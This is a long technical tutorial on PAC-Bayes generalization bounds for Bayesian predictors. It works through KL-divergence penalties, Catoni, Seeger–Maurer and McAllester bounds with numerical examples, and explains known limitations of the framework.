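# Bounding and Monitoring the Generalization Error of Bayesian Predictors with KL Divergence

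## The quantities being bounded, and the tools every bound uses

A Bayesian predictor makes its predictions from a probability distribution over many candidate models, whereas most other learning methods choose a single model. The learner starts with a prior distribution and updates it to a posterior after seeing data. Learners usually do better on the examples they trained on than on new ones, and a generalization bound is a mathematical limit on that difference. Many such bounds depend on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If the posterior stays close to the prior, the learner has had little opportunity to fit chance patterns in its sample. The subject grew out of theorems that Shawe-Taylor, Williamson and McAllester proved in the late 1990s, and Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, counts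 hundreds of papers since.

### Risk on new data and risk on the sample

The symbol w stands for a model, which might be the weights of a neural network or a single number. A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected risk L(w) is the average loss of w on new data from the true distribution. The empirical risk L̂(w) is its average loss on the n training examples. The learner can compute L̂(w) but not L(w), because the true distribution is unknown.

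For a model that someone fixed before seeing the data, the two are close. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives the standard statement from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its mean. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(w) ≤ L̂(w) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

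With one classifier, 10,000 labelled examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.012. If the classifier errs on 3% of the examples, its true error rate is at most 4.2%, with 95% confidence.

This fails when the learner uses the same examples to choose the model. In Seldin's example, a learner tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and the learner sees n of them and can pick any mapping from IDs to "even" or "odd". Some mapping fits the sample perfectly, so the learner can reach zero empirical risk. But on the students it has not seen, at least half of the total, the mapping is no better than guessing, so the expected risk is at least 1/4.

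The usual fix is the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the candidates. With M candidates, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ). Choosing the best of 100 classifiers on those 10,000 examples raises the allowance only from 0.012 to 0.019. But a Bayesian learner's models usually form a continuum, so M is infinite and the union bound gives no useful limit on the error. Bounds for these learners use KL divergence in place of ln M.

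All of this assumes that the examples are independent and that new data come from the same distribution as the old. Seldin warns that the guarantees do not hold for a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter.

### Prior, posterior, and two ways to predict

The prior π is a distribution over models that the learner fixes without looking at the data used in the bound. The posterior ρ is any distribution over models that the learner chooses after seeing the data. The generalization gap, E_ρ[L(w)] − E_ρ[L̂(w)], is the expected risk minus the empirical risk, both averaged over models w drawn from ρ.

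PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") uses "posterior" more broadly than Bayesian statistics, where it means the prior times the likelihood, rescaled to sum to one. In PAC-Bayes theory, the posterior need not be related to the prior in this way, and researchers often obtain it by minimising a generalization bound, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes. The prior need not reflect anyone's beliefs, and a poor one loosens the bound without invalidating it. The guarantee covers every posterior, including the Bayes posterior, though Seldin notes that a different posterior typically has the smallest bound.

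The Gibbs posterior connects the two traditions. It is the prior times exp(−γ L̂(w)), normalized, where γ sets how heavily the data count. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. With this loss, exp(−n L̂(w)) is the probability that w gave to the whole sample, so the Gibbs posterior at γ = n is the Bayes posterior.

There are two ways to predict with a posterior ρ. A randomised predictor draws one model from ρ for each new case and uses that model's prediction. Most PAC-Bayes bounds concern this predictor, whose expected risk is E_ρ[L(w)], the quantity in the gap above. The posterior predictive, which most Bayesians use, averages the models' predictions over ρ into one forecast.

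Under log loss, the posterior predictive is never worse than the randomised predictor is on average. Suppose two equally weighted models give probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 to the event that occurs. The randomised predictor's loss is 0.105 or 2.303, with an average of 1.204, while the posterior predictive gives the event probability 0.5 and has a loss of 0.693. Alquier shows that the same ordering holds for every convex loss, so a bound on the randomised predictor's average loss also bounds the loss of the posterior predictive. This guarantee fails for error counts, which are not convex. If two of three equally weighted classifiers are wrong on every input, the randomised predictor is wrong two-thirds of the time, but their majority vote is always wrong.

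### Four questions a bound may answer

PAC-Bayes bounds give a learner with one training sample and one posterior an upper bound on that posterior's expected risk, E_ρ[L(w)]. The learner can compute the bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, for all posteriors at once. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) also describes the "single-draw" bound, which covers one model drawn once from the posterior. This is closer to how people deploy neural networks, but the guarantee then applies only to one particular posterior.

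Someone studying a learning method rather than a single run of it may instead want to know the average generalization gap over training samples. Bounds on this average use the mutual information between the model and the data, which is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their marginals. These bounds give no guarantee for the particular sample used in training.

Neither kind of bound shows how much a learner could still improve. In Alquier's example, a certificate that the error rate is at most 0.12 with 99% confidence doesn't show whether a larger sample would lower the rate. That requires a bound on excess risk, the gap between the learner's expected loss and the loss attainable by someone who knows the true model's parameters. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) bounds the smallest such gap attainable from the data by a conditional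 mutual information, which measures how much information the parameters would still provide about the next outcome, given the data so far. This result assumes that the true model is drawn from the prior, so it gives no guarantee if the true model lies outside the prior's range. PAC-Bayes assumes nothing about the data distribution beyond independent draws, so the two kinds of result are not interchangeable.

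The last question is how much one more example would change the risk, which matters to anyone who pays for labels. Ishibashi and Hino (2020), in *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds*, bound the drop in expected risk from the old posterior to the new one by KL(old‖new) plus a constant. The bound holds with certainty, so it has no δ. Its weakness is the constant, which depends only on the range of the loss and does not shrink with more data. For losses between 0 and 1 the constant is 0.24, which is too large to be informative for a classifier with a 10% error rate, since its risk can fall by at most 0.1.

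### KL divergence

The KL divergence KL(ρ‖π) is the average, under ρ, of log(ρ(w)/π(w)). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Two models are enough for a calculation. Let the prior give A and B probability 0.5 each, and let the data be nine times as probable under A as under B. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 0.9 and 0.1, and

KL(ρ‖π) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

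If the data had ruled out B, the divergence would have been ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The order of the arguments matters, and in the same example KL(π‖ρ) is 0.511. When the two points stand for "error" and "no error", the same sum compares two error rates, and Seldin writes it as lowercase kl.

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is infinite if the posterior puts weight where the prior puts none. With a continuous prior, a posterior that puts all its weight on a single model therefore has infinite divergence, so PAC-Bayes bounds mostly concern posteriors with some spread. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that changing the coordinates of w leaves the divergence unchanged, as long as both distributions are transformed in the same way.

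Seldin compares older complexity measures, which depend on the whole set of models, to a buffet where customers pay at the entrance, and KL divergence to one where they pay at the exit for the dishes they took.

### The change-of-measure inequality

Nearly every bound in this field starts from one inequality. For any function h of the model and any distributions ρ and π,

E_ρ[h] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log E_π[exp h].

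The proof takes one step. Move the divergence to the left and combine the logarithms:

E_ρ[h] − KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[ log( exp(h) · π/ρ ) ] ≤ log E_ρ[ exp(h) · π/ρ ] ≤ log E_π[exp h].

The first inequality is Jensen's, since the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. In the second, the factor π/ρ turns an average over ρ into an average over π, with equality when ρ covers every model that π does.

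If h is 1 for model A and 0 for model B in the example above, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.368 + 0.620 = 0.988. The two sides are equal when ρ is proportional to π · exp(h), which here puts probability 0.731 on A. When h = −γ L̂(w), this ρ is the Gibbs posterior, so the Gibbs posterior minimizes E_ρ[L̂(w)] + KL(ρ‖π)/γ over ρ.

Most papers call the inequality the Donsker–Varadhan formula, after a 1976 proof of the general case. Alquier finds the finite case in an exercise in Kullback's 1959 book, and *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (2023) traces the formula to Gibbs in 1902. According to that paper, "applying Donsker–Varadhan" can mean at least three different techniques in the literature.

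To apply this to generalization, set h(w) = λ(L(w) − L̂(w)) for some positive number λ, so that h(w) measures how much the sample understates the loss of model w. The left side is then λ times the generalization gap, which the learner wants to limit. On the right side, only the KL term depends on the learner's choice of posterior ρ. The other term, log E_π[exp h], depends on the sample and the prior.

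The only random quantity left to control is the average of exp(h) over the prior π. Because π was fixed before the data arrived, Hoeffding's inequality applies to each model it covers. For losses between 0 and 1, the mean of exp(h) over samples is therefore at most exp(λ²/8n), and the mean of the prior average has the same limit. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average is at most 1/δ times its mean. The proof in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) follows these steps. Whenever the prior average is within this limit, the resulting bound holds for every posterior simultaneously, because the change of measure involves no probability. The learner can therefore try many posteriors on the data and choose any of them. If the prior had depended on the same data, its models would not be fixed and the Hoeffding step would fail.

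A special case shows why the penalty is a KL divergence. Suppose the learner keeps only a set of models that held 0.001 of the prior's weight and leaves their relative weights unchanged. The divergence is then ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. If every model in the set looked good by luck, with a large h, the prior average of e^h would include their large values at one-thousandth weight. A bound on that average therefore limits h on the set, with an extra allowance of ln 1000. With M equally weighted models and a posterior that picks one, the allowance is ln M, as in the union bound.

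### A Gaussian example

One small model allows exact calculation of the quantities that the bounds limit. The unknown w is a mean, the prior on it is N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation is w plus noise of variance 1. After n observations with average z̄, the Bayes posterior is

ρₙ = N( n·z̄/(n+1), 1/(n+1) ).

The prior acts like one extra observation at zero. At n = 100 the posterior variance is 1/101 = 0.0099, so the learner knows w to within about 0.1. Write m for the posterior mean. The standard formula for two normal distributions gives

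KL(ρₙ‖π) = ½[ ln(n+1) + 1/(n+1) − 1 + m² ],

which at n = 100 is 1.81 + m²/2. If the observations average 0.5, then m = 0.495 and the divergence is 1.94 nats.

Under log loss, a forecaster who knows the true mean μ has an expected risk of 1.419 nats, which comes from the noise alone, and a model w has an expected risk of 1.419 + ½(w − μ)². The four questions then have exact answers at n = 100.

| Question | Exact value | Nats at n = 100 |
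|---|---|---|
| Risk of this posterior, given the sample (randomised predictor) | 1.419 + ½(m − μ)² + ½/(n+1) | 1.424 + ½(m − μ)² |
| Average gap over samples | 1/(n+1) | 0.0099 |
| Excess risk of the posterior predictive over knowing μ | ½ ln(1 + 1/(n+1)) | 0.0049 |
| Average fall in the randomised predictor's risk from one more example | 1/((n+1)(n+2)) | 0.000097 |

The average gap does not depend on μ. The only term in L(w) − L̂(w) that involves w is w(z̄ − μ), and the other terms average to zero over samples, so the gap comes entirely from the posterior mean shifting with the sample mean's error, z̄ − μ. The last two rows average over μ drawn from the prior, as Xu and Raginsky assume. Under the same average, the randomised predictor's excess risk is 0.0099, about twice that of the posterior predictive and about a hundred times the amount by which one more example would reduce it.

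Log loss has no upper bound in this model, since an observation can be arbitrarily far from w. The Hoeffding step above needs a bounded loss, so it does not cover the Gaussian example as it stands.

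## Bounding a posterior's error from its training data

The second running example is a binary classifier trained on n = 10,000 independent labelled examples. It meets the bounded-loss requirement because the loss on each prediction is either 0 or 1. Its posterior ρ has an average training error of 0.05, its divergence from the prior, KL(ρ‖π), is 200 nats, and δ is 0.05. Three standard PAC-Bayes bounds limit its expected error to 0.107, 0.151 and 0.152. All three are proved the same way and differ mainly in how they measure the distance between training error and true error.

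### The derivation

Hoeffding's inequality for each fixed model, followed by Markov's inequality, limits the prior average as explained earlier. For any λ > 0 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ln E_π[ exp( λ(L(w) − L̂(w)) ) ] ≤ λ²/8n + ln(1/δ).

The change-of-measure inequality, with h = λ(L − L̂), carries this from the prior to every posterior. It gives λ·E_ρ[L − L̂] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + λ²/8n + ln(1/δ), and division by λ yields

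E_ρ[L(w)] ≤ E_ρ[L̂(w)] + λ/8n + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

This is Catoni's bound.

### Catoni's form and the posterior that minimises it

The bound depends on the choice of λ. For the classifier, λ = 4,030 gives a bound of 0.151, while λ = 1,000 gives 0.265 and λ = 10,000 gives 0.195. The best value is √(8n(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))), which depends on the posterior and therefore on the data, but the proof holds only for a λ fixed before seeing the data. The usual solution is to fix a list of candidates in advance and apply a union bound over them. With the 14 powers of two from 1 to 8,192, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(14/δ), and the best candidate, 4,096, still gives 0.151.

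For a fixed λ, Catoni's bound depends on the posterior only through the sum E_ρ[L̂] + KL(ρ‖π)/λ. The Gibbs posterior with γ = λ, written ρ_λ, minimises this sum and therefore the bound. Any other posterior ρ raises the bound by exactly KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ, so the minimiser is unique.

Two classifiers, each with prior weight 0.5, show the trade-off between training error and divergence from the prior. Their training errors are 0.05 and 0.06, and λ = 100. The sum of average training error and KL/λ is 0.0569 with all the weight on the better classifier and 0.0550 with the prior weights. The Gibbs posterior gives the two classifiers weights 0.731 and 0.269, which lowers the sum to 0.0538. At λ = 4,030, it puts practically all its weight on the better classifier.

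Alquier points out that changing λ in a Gibbs posterior changes both the learner and the bound. When the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it will probably give poor predictions.

### The kl form

Hoeffding's inequality makes the same allowance whatever the error rate. But with 10,000 examples, the training error of a fixed classifier with a true error rate of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.005, and at a true rate of 0.05 the figure is 0.0022. A bound that accounts for this can be much tighter at low error rates. It measures the gap by the KL divergence between two error rates,

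kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and the proof runs as before with h(w) = n·kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)) in place of λ(L − L̂).

The step for one fixed model needs a new inequality. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved that for losses between 0 and 1 and n ≥ 8,

E_S[ exp( n·kl(L̂(w)‖L(w)) ) ] ≤ 2√n.

The proof first uses convexity to show that losses of exactly 0 or 1 are the worst case. The average is then a sum over the possible numbers of errors. The true error rate appears in both the binomial probability and the exponential and cancels in each term, so the sum depends only on n. Stirling's formula bounds the sum by roughly √(πn/2) + 2, which is 127 at n = 10,000, compared with 200 for the simpler bound 2√n.

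Markov's inequality and the change of measure then apply as they did above. One more use of Jensen's inequality moves the average over ρ inside kl, which is convex in its two arguments together. The result, which holds for all posteriors at once with probability at least 1 − δ, is

kl( E_ρ[L̂] ‖ E_ρ[L] ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Seeger proved the original version, and Maurer replaced its ln(2n) with ln(2√n) and its divisor n − 1 with n. At n = 10,000, a bound with a failure probability of 1 in 100 under Seeger's version has one below 1 in 10,000 under Maurer's.

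Maurer's proof cannot eliminate the remaining ln(2√n), because the average it bounds is at least √n for 0/1 losses. The term adds only 0.0005 to the right side at n = 10,000, but 0.053 at n = 50. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) shows that a broad family of PAC-Bayes bounds cannot, in expectation, be tighter than the kl form with this term deleted, and leaves open whether any bound can be that tight. In its small-data experiments, PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound computed on a held-out test set, but an exact binomial calculation on a test set gave a tighter bound than either.

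### Inverting the kl form

For the classifier, the right side is (200 + ln 4,000)/10,000 = 208.29/10,000 = 0.0208. The expected error is therefore at most the largest p for which kl(0.05‖p) ≤ 0.0208. No simple formula gives this p, but kl(0.05‖p) rises steadily as p increases from 0.05, so we can find it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. At p = 0.15 the divergence is 0.0507, which exceeds 0.0208, so the answer lies between 0.05 and 0.15. Each row below shows the result for the midpoint of the remaining interval.

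| Trial p | kl(0.05‖p) | Compared with 0.02083 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1000 | 0.01671 | below, so go up |
| 0.1250 | 0.03231 | above, so go down |
| 0.1125 | 0.02410 | above, so go down |
| 0.1063 | 0.02030 | below, so go up |
| 0.1094 | 0.02217 | above, so go down |
| 0.1078 | 0.02123 | above, so go down |
| 0.1070 | 0.02076 | below, so go up |

A few more steps settle on 0.107. With 95% confidence, the randomised predictor errs on at most 10.7% of new cases.

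### The square-root form, and which to use

Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns the kl form into one that needs no inversion:

E_ρ[L] ≤ E_ρ[L̂] + √( ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / 2n ).

This is McAllester's bound with Maurer's logarithm. For the classifier, the square-root term is 0.102 and the bound is 0.152. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states McAllester's theorem with ln(2n/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ), which gives a bound of 0.153.

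Pinsker's inequality loosens the bound most when the training error is low. If the classifier had made no training errors, the kl form would give 1 − exp(−0.0208) = 0.021 and the square-root form 0.102. At a training error of 0.45, both give 0.552. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) gives a formula that explains this pattern. Most PAC-Bayes bounds reduce to it after slight loosening, and it bounds the gap by √(L̂·KL/n) + KL/n, up to constants and logarithms. The training error L̂ multiplies the divergence inside the root, so at zero training error only KL/n remains.

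| Form | Bound for the classifier | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| kl (Seeger–Maurer) | 0.107 | certifying a finished posterior, above all one with low training error |
| Catoni, λ = 4,030 fixed beforehand | 0.151 | choosing the posterior, since the minimiser is known exactly |
| Square root (McAllester) | 0.152 | estimates by hand, and seeing how KL and n trade off |

A learner can use Catoni's form to guide training and then the kl form to certify the result, because the kl form holds for every posterior, including a Gibbs posterior whose λ the learner tuned on the training data. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) describes the kl form as one of the tightest known generalization bounds and uses it as the baseline in its experiments.

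### How the bound moves with KL and n

The table keeps the training error at 0.05 and δ at 0.05.

| n | KL(ρ‖π) in nats | kl form | Square-root form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.077 | 0.104 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.107 | 0.152 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.207 | 0.275 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.503 | 0.550 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.306 | 0.372 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.065 | 0.082 |

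Apart from the small logarithm, the bound depends on the divergence and the sample size only through the ratio KL/n, so increasing both tenfold leaves it about the same. Raising the confidence has much less effect. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 moves the classifier's bound from 0.107 to 0.108.

Two comparisons give a feel for 200 nats. If the models are discrete, a posterior can sit on a single model f, and its divergence is then −ln π(f). A model with prior probability 2⁻²⁸⁹, for instance one that takes 289 bits to write down, costs 200 nats. For continuous parameters, Alquier works with a prior that is normal with mean 0 and variance σ² in each of d parameters, and a posterior with mean vector m and standard deviation σ/√n in each. The divergence is

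KL(ρ‖π) = ‖m‖²/2σ² + (d/2)( ln n + 1/n − 1 ).

At n = 10,000, the second part is 4.1 nats per parameter, so about 49 parameters contribute 200 nats, not counting any movement of the mean.

The rows for different n are somewhat optimistic, because the divergence seldom stays constant as data accumulate. By the same formula, each tenfold increase in n adds 1.15 nats per parameter here, which is slow enough for KL/n to shrink towards zero. Maurer regards growth faster than logarithmic as the generic case in machine learning, and the bound then tightens more slowly than the table suggests.

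### What breaks when an assumption fails

**The bound requires independent examples from one distribution.** If a faulty data pipeline copied each of 100 examples 100 times, the file would have 10,000 rows, and the kl form with n = 10,000 would give a bound of 0.107. But only 100 examples are independent, and with n = 100 the bound is 0.907. New cases must come from the same distribution too. If a fifth of them come from a population that the sample left out, the classifier might get all of those wrong, and the guarantee weakens from 0.107 to 0.8 × 0.107 + 0.2 = 0.286.

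The kl form of the bound assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1. Consider a predictor whose loss is 0 except in one case out of 100,000, when it is 1,000,000. Its expected loss is 10, but a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of missing the rare case, which makes the training loss exactly 0. Applying the kl form without rescaling the losses would then give an upper limit below 0.001 on the expected loss if the KL divergence is zero. If the learner knows the maximum loss, dividing all losses by it makes the bound valid again, but the limit in this example becomes 829 after converting back to the original scale. For losses with no maximum, such as log loss, *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) uses a version of Catoni's bound in which a term that depends on the unknown data distribution replaces λ²/8n.

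The bound requires a prior fixed before the data are seen, and Seldin's birthday example shows how it can fail otherwise. A learner draws 10,000 times at random, with replacement, from 20,000 students. It builds a table that maps each student's ID number to an "even" or "odd" birthday, correct for every student drawn, and then uses this table as both prior and posterior. The divergence and the training error are both 0, so the kl form bounds the error by 0.0008. But the draws missed about 12,130 students, and the table is right about only half of those, so its true error is about 0.30.

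The bound holds if the prior is chosen without using the sample. Suppose the prior is uniform over all possible tables and the posterior is uniform over the tables that fit the sample. Each of the roughly 7,870 students drawn then adds ln 2 to the divergence, for a total of 5,455 nats, which gives a valid bound of 0.42.

The formula for the bound does not show whether the prior was chosen after seeing the training data. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, a learner who works with whole numbers modulo 19 observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀ include a perfect fit, f(x) = x, which predicts f(0) = 0. The 361 cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also include a perfect fit, but it predicts f(0) = 9. With a uniform prior on either family, a posterior concentrated on the perfect fit has a KL divergence of ln 361 ≈ 5.9 nats from the prior.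 However, the leading terms x³ − 4x² were taken from a curve already fitted to the three points. A prior on the cubic family would have been legitimate only if it had been chosen before seeing those points.

The prior only has to be independent of the data used to compute the bound, so it can be built from one part of the data if the bound is computed on the rest. The theorem also holds for a prior that depends on the true distribution, though nobody can write one down in practice. The sample size needs to be fixed in advance too, because recomputing the bound as data arrive and stopping at a good value gives the learner several chances to get that value by luck.

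### Reading a vacuous bound

The kl form never gives a number above 1, so a vacuous result can be hard to spot. The right comparison is the error rate of a predictor that uses no data, which is 0.5 for two equally common classes, 0.9 for ten, and 0.05 when 95% of cases belong to one class. A certificate of 0.107 is therefore vacuous in the last case.

A vacuous bound is not evidence that a classifier is bad. The classifier with a divergence of 5,000 nats has a bound of 0.503, but its true error may still be close to its training error of 0.05. The bound shows only that an error of one half cannot be ruled out with this prior and sample size. For the same reason, a classifier with a higher bound than another does not necessarily have a higher error.

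The bound certifies an error of at most p only if the divergence is at most n·kl(0.05‖p) − ln(2√n/δ). For the classifier, this limit is 159 nats at p = 0.10, 499 nats at p = 0.15 and 4,938 nats at p = 0.50. If the divergence is 5,000 nats, certifying 15% requires either reducing it tenfold, through a better prior or a more spread-out posterior, or increasing the sample about tenfold while the divergence stays the same.

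### Learnable problems that no prior can certify

Sometimes no better prior exists, as Livni and Moran proved for one of the easiest learning problems in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020). A threshold classifier labels a whole number x as + if x is greater than some k, and as − otherwise. If a learner picks any k that agrees with the sample, fewer than 50 examples are enough for an error below 1/4 with 99% confidence, however many possible values of k there are.

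With a uniform prior over N possible thresholds, a posterior on one of them has a divergence of ln N, which is 44.4 nats for N = 2⁶⁴. If there are no training errors, the kl form gives a vacuous bound of 0.63 with 50 examples and a bound of 0.005 with 10,000. The sample that the bound requires grows without limit as N does, although the learner needs no more examples than before.

Livni and Moran showed that a better prior or learner does not remove this limitation. For any learning algorithm, sample size, and number B, there is a distribution that some threshold labels perfectly, but on which there is a probability of at least 1/16 that either the divergence exceeds B or the expected error exceeds 1/4. This holds for every prior, even one tailored to that distribution.

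The proof has to find a bad distribution for each algorithm separately, because no single distribution is bad for every learner. A learner who knew the distribution of x in advance could pick about 1/ε thresholds that approximate all the others to within ε. A uniform prior on those thresholds would keep the divergence near ln(1/ε).

The proof uses Ramsey theory, the study of regular patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. For any algorithm there is a large set of numbers on which its output depends almost entirely on the order of the examples and their labels. An accurate learner's predictions must switch from mostly − to mostly + somewhere, and on this set the switch happens at one of the training examples. If that example moves along the set, the switch moves with it. The posteriors for different positions are then so unlike one another that no prior can be close to most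 of them, and the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the set's size.

According to the NeurIPS meta-review, referees of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) objected that it used a PAC-Bayes bound that is far from tight and that one-dimensional classification has little practical interest. The rebuttal was that Seeger's bound can also fail, and that the result extends to any family that contains the one-dimensional classifiers, such as linear classifiers in higher dimensions. The paper itself points out a more serious weakness. For a finite number N of possible thresholds, it proves only that the sample size must grow with log\* N, the number of times one must take logarithms to bring N to 1 or less. For N = 2⁶⁴ that number is 5, so the theorem rules out very little on a computer, where every number has finite precision.

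Livni and Moran also asked which families of classifiers do have useful bounds. Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023) assembled the answer in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, partly from other researchers' results. They ask whether a family has an accurate learner whose KL divergence from a prior grows more slowly than the sample size n, so that KL/n goes to zero. If the prior may depend on the data distribution, such a learner exists exactly when the family's Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary, presenting examples one at a time, can force the best possible learner to make. It is infinite for unlimited thresholds, because the adversary can keep placing the next example in the middle of the remaining range.

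In practice, one prior must serve for all distributions, which makes the condition stricter. Moran and colleagues proved that the family must then have a learner with pure differential privacy, meaning that changing one training example can alter the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Linear classifiers that separate the classes with a margin have such a learner, but thresholds on the real line do not. When a family has one, some learner's divergence grows only like ln n. The result shows only that a suitable learner exists, not that a particular algorithm, such as the one a practitioner already uses, is suitable.

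Grünwald and colleagues avoided this limitation by changing what the prior may depend on. They imagine a second sample of n examples, the ghost sample, and pair each training example with a ghost example. The prior may depend on all 2n examples but not on which member of each pair was used for training. Thresholds can split 2n points in only 2n + 1 ways, so the prior can give every split positive weight. For a suitable learner, the divergence is then at most ln(2n), or 9.9 nats at n = 10,000, even though there are infinitely many thresholds. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the classical measure of how rich a family of classifiers is, and for a family of VC dimension d the bound is d·ln(2n). Nobody has to collect the ghost sample, because the bound holds whatever it contains.

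This recovers the classical rates of learning, but the constants are too large for a certificate. The high-probability version of the theorem includes a term 24 ln(1/δ)/(η√n), where η is at most 0.139. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is at least 5.2, and bringing it below 0.5 takes more than a million examples. The version that averages over training samples doesn't have this term, and for thresholds with noise-free labels the average gap at n = 10,000 is at most 0.029.

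## Log loss, the marginal likelihood and averaged predictions

The bounds so far cover losses with a known maximum, such as error counts. Bayesian learners usually score their models by log loss, which has no maximum, so a guarantee is harder to obtain. With log loss, the trade-off between training error and KL divergence corresponds to the marginal likelihood, which Bayesian statisticians already use to compare models.

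### The Bayes posterior as a minimiser

The marginal likelihood Z is the probability that the prior-weighted average of all the models gives to the whole sample. Under log loss, Z = E_π[exp(−n L̂(w))], and Bayes' rule reads ρₙ(w) = π(w) exp(−n L̂(w))/Z. Taking logarithms gives ln(ρₙ(w)/π(w)) = −n L̂(w) − ln Z, and averaging both sides over ρₙ gives

n·E_ρₙ[L̂(w)] + KL(ρₙ‖π) = −ln Z.

Under log loss, the Bayes posterior is the Gibbs posterior at γ = n. It therefore uniquely minimises n × empirical risk + KL to the prior, and the minimum value is the negative log marginal likelihood.

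The Gaussian example confirms this. Suppose that 100 observations have a sample mean of 1 and a mean squared deviation of 1 around it. The Bayes posterior is N(0.990, 0.0099), and its empirical risk is

½ ln 2π + ½(1 + 0.0099² + 0.0099) = 1.424 nats.

Its divergence from the prior is 2.303 nats, or 0.023 per example, so the sum is 1.447 nats per example. The marginal likelihood also has a direct formula in this model:

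−ln Z = 50 ln 2π + ½ ln 101 + ½(200 − 100²/101) = 144.70,

which is again 1.447 per example. A posterior with the same mean and twice the standard deviation would raise the total by 0.807 nats.

Z is the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to each observation after seeing the earlier ones. So 1.447 is also the learner's average log loss when it predicts the 100 observations one at a time, starting from the prior.

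The divergence term penalises flexibility that does not improve the fit. If the sample mean were 0.1 instead of 1, the flexible model, whose mean is unknown, would have the same empirical risk as a model that fixes the mean at 0, namely 1.424. But the divergence would be 1.82 nats for the flexible model and zero for the fixed-mean model, so the fixed-mean model's marginal likelihood would be about 6 times as high.

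*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* uses the identity to show that, if several models share the same loss constants and start with equal weight, the one with the highest marginal likelihood also has the lowest PAC-Bayes bound. One experiment fits polynomials of degrees 1 through 7 to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The divergence grows with each degree, while the empirical risk falls sharply from degree 2 to degree 3 and only slightly afterwards. The marginal likelihood is therefore highest at degree 3, and the risk on 1,000 test points tends to rise for degrees above 4.

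*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) describes Catoni's bound for the randomised predictor, a single draw from the Bayes posterior, as a monotonic function of the marginal likelihood when the likelihood is bounded. The marginal likelihood ranks guarantees for single draws, and the ranking for averaged predictions can differ.

### The constant that does not shrink

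A general form of Catoni's bound covers losses without a maximum. For any γ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all posteriors at once,

E_ρ[L(w)] ≤ E_ρ[L̂(w)] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ )/γ,

where Ψ is the logarithm of the average of exp(γ(L(w) − L̂(w))) over both the prior and the samples. The Bayes posterior minimises the right side when γ = n. Limiting Ψ requires an assumption about how widely each model's loss varies from one example to the next. In the table, ℓ is the loss of model w on one random example, and the conditions must hold for every model that the prior covers.

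| Type of loss | Condition | Ψ/γ is at most | At γ = n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | ℓ lies between a and b | γ(b − a)²/8n | (b − a)²/8 |
| Sub-Gaussian | E exp(t(L(w) − ℓ)) ≤ exp(t²s²/2) for t > 0 | γs²/2n | s²/2 |
| Sub-gamma | E exp(t(L(w) − ℓ)) ≤ exp(t²s²/(2 − 2ct)) for 0 < t < 1/c | γs²/(2n − 2cγ) | s²/(2 − 2c) |

A sub-Gaussian loss has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance s². A sub-gamma loss may have somewhat heavier tails, which the scale c controls. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* gives the constant for bounded losses as ½(b − a)², but Hoeffding's lemma, as Alquier states it, gives ⅛(b − a)².

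The constants in the last column do not depend on n. A binary classifier that always reports probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 has a log loss between 0.105 and 2.303, so its constant is 0.603. Even with the lowest possible training loss and unlimited data, the bound is at least 0.105 + 0.603 = 0.708 nats. This exceeds the loss of 0.693 for a predictor that always reports 0.5, so the bound is vacuous at every sample size.

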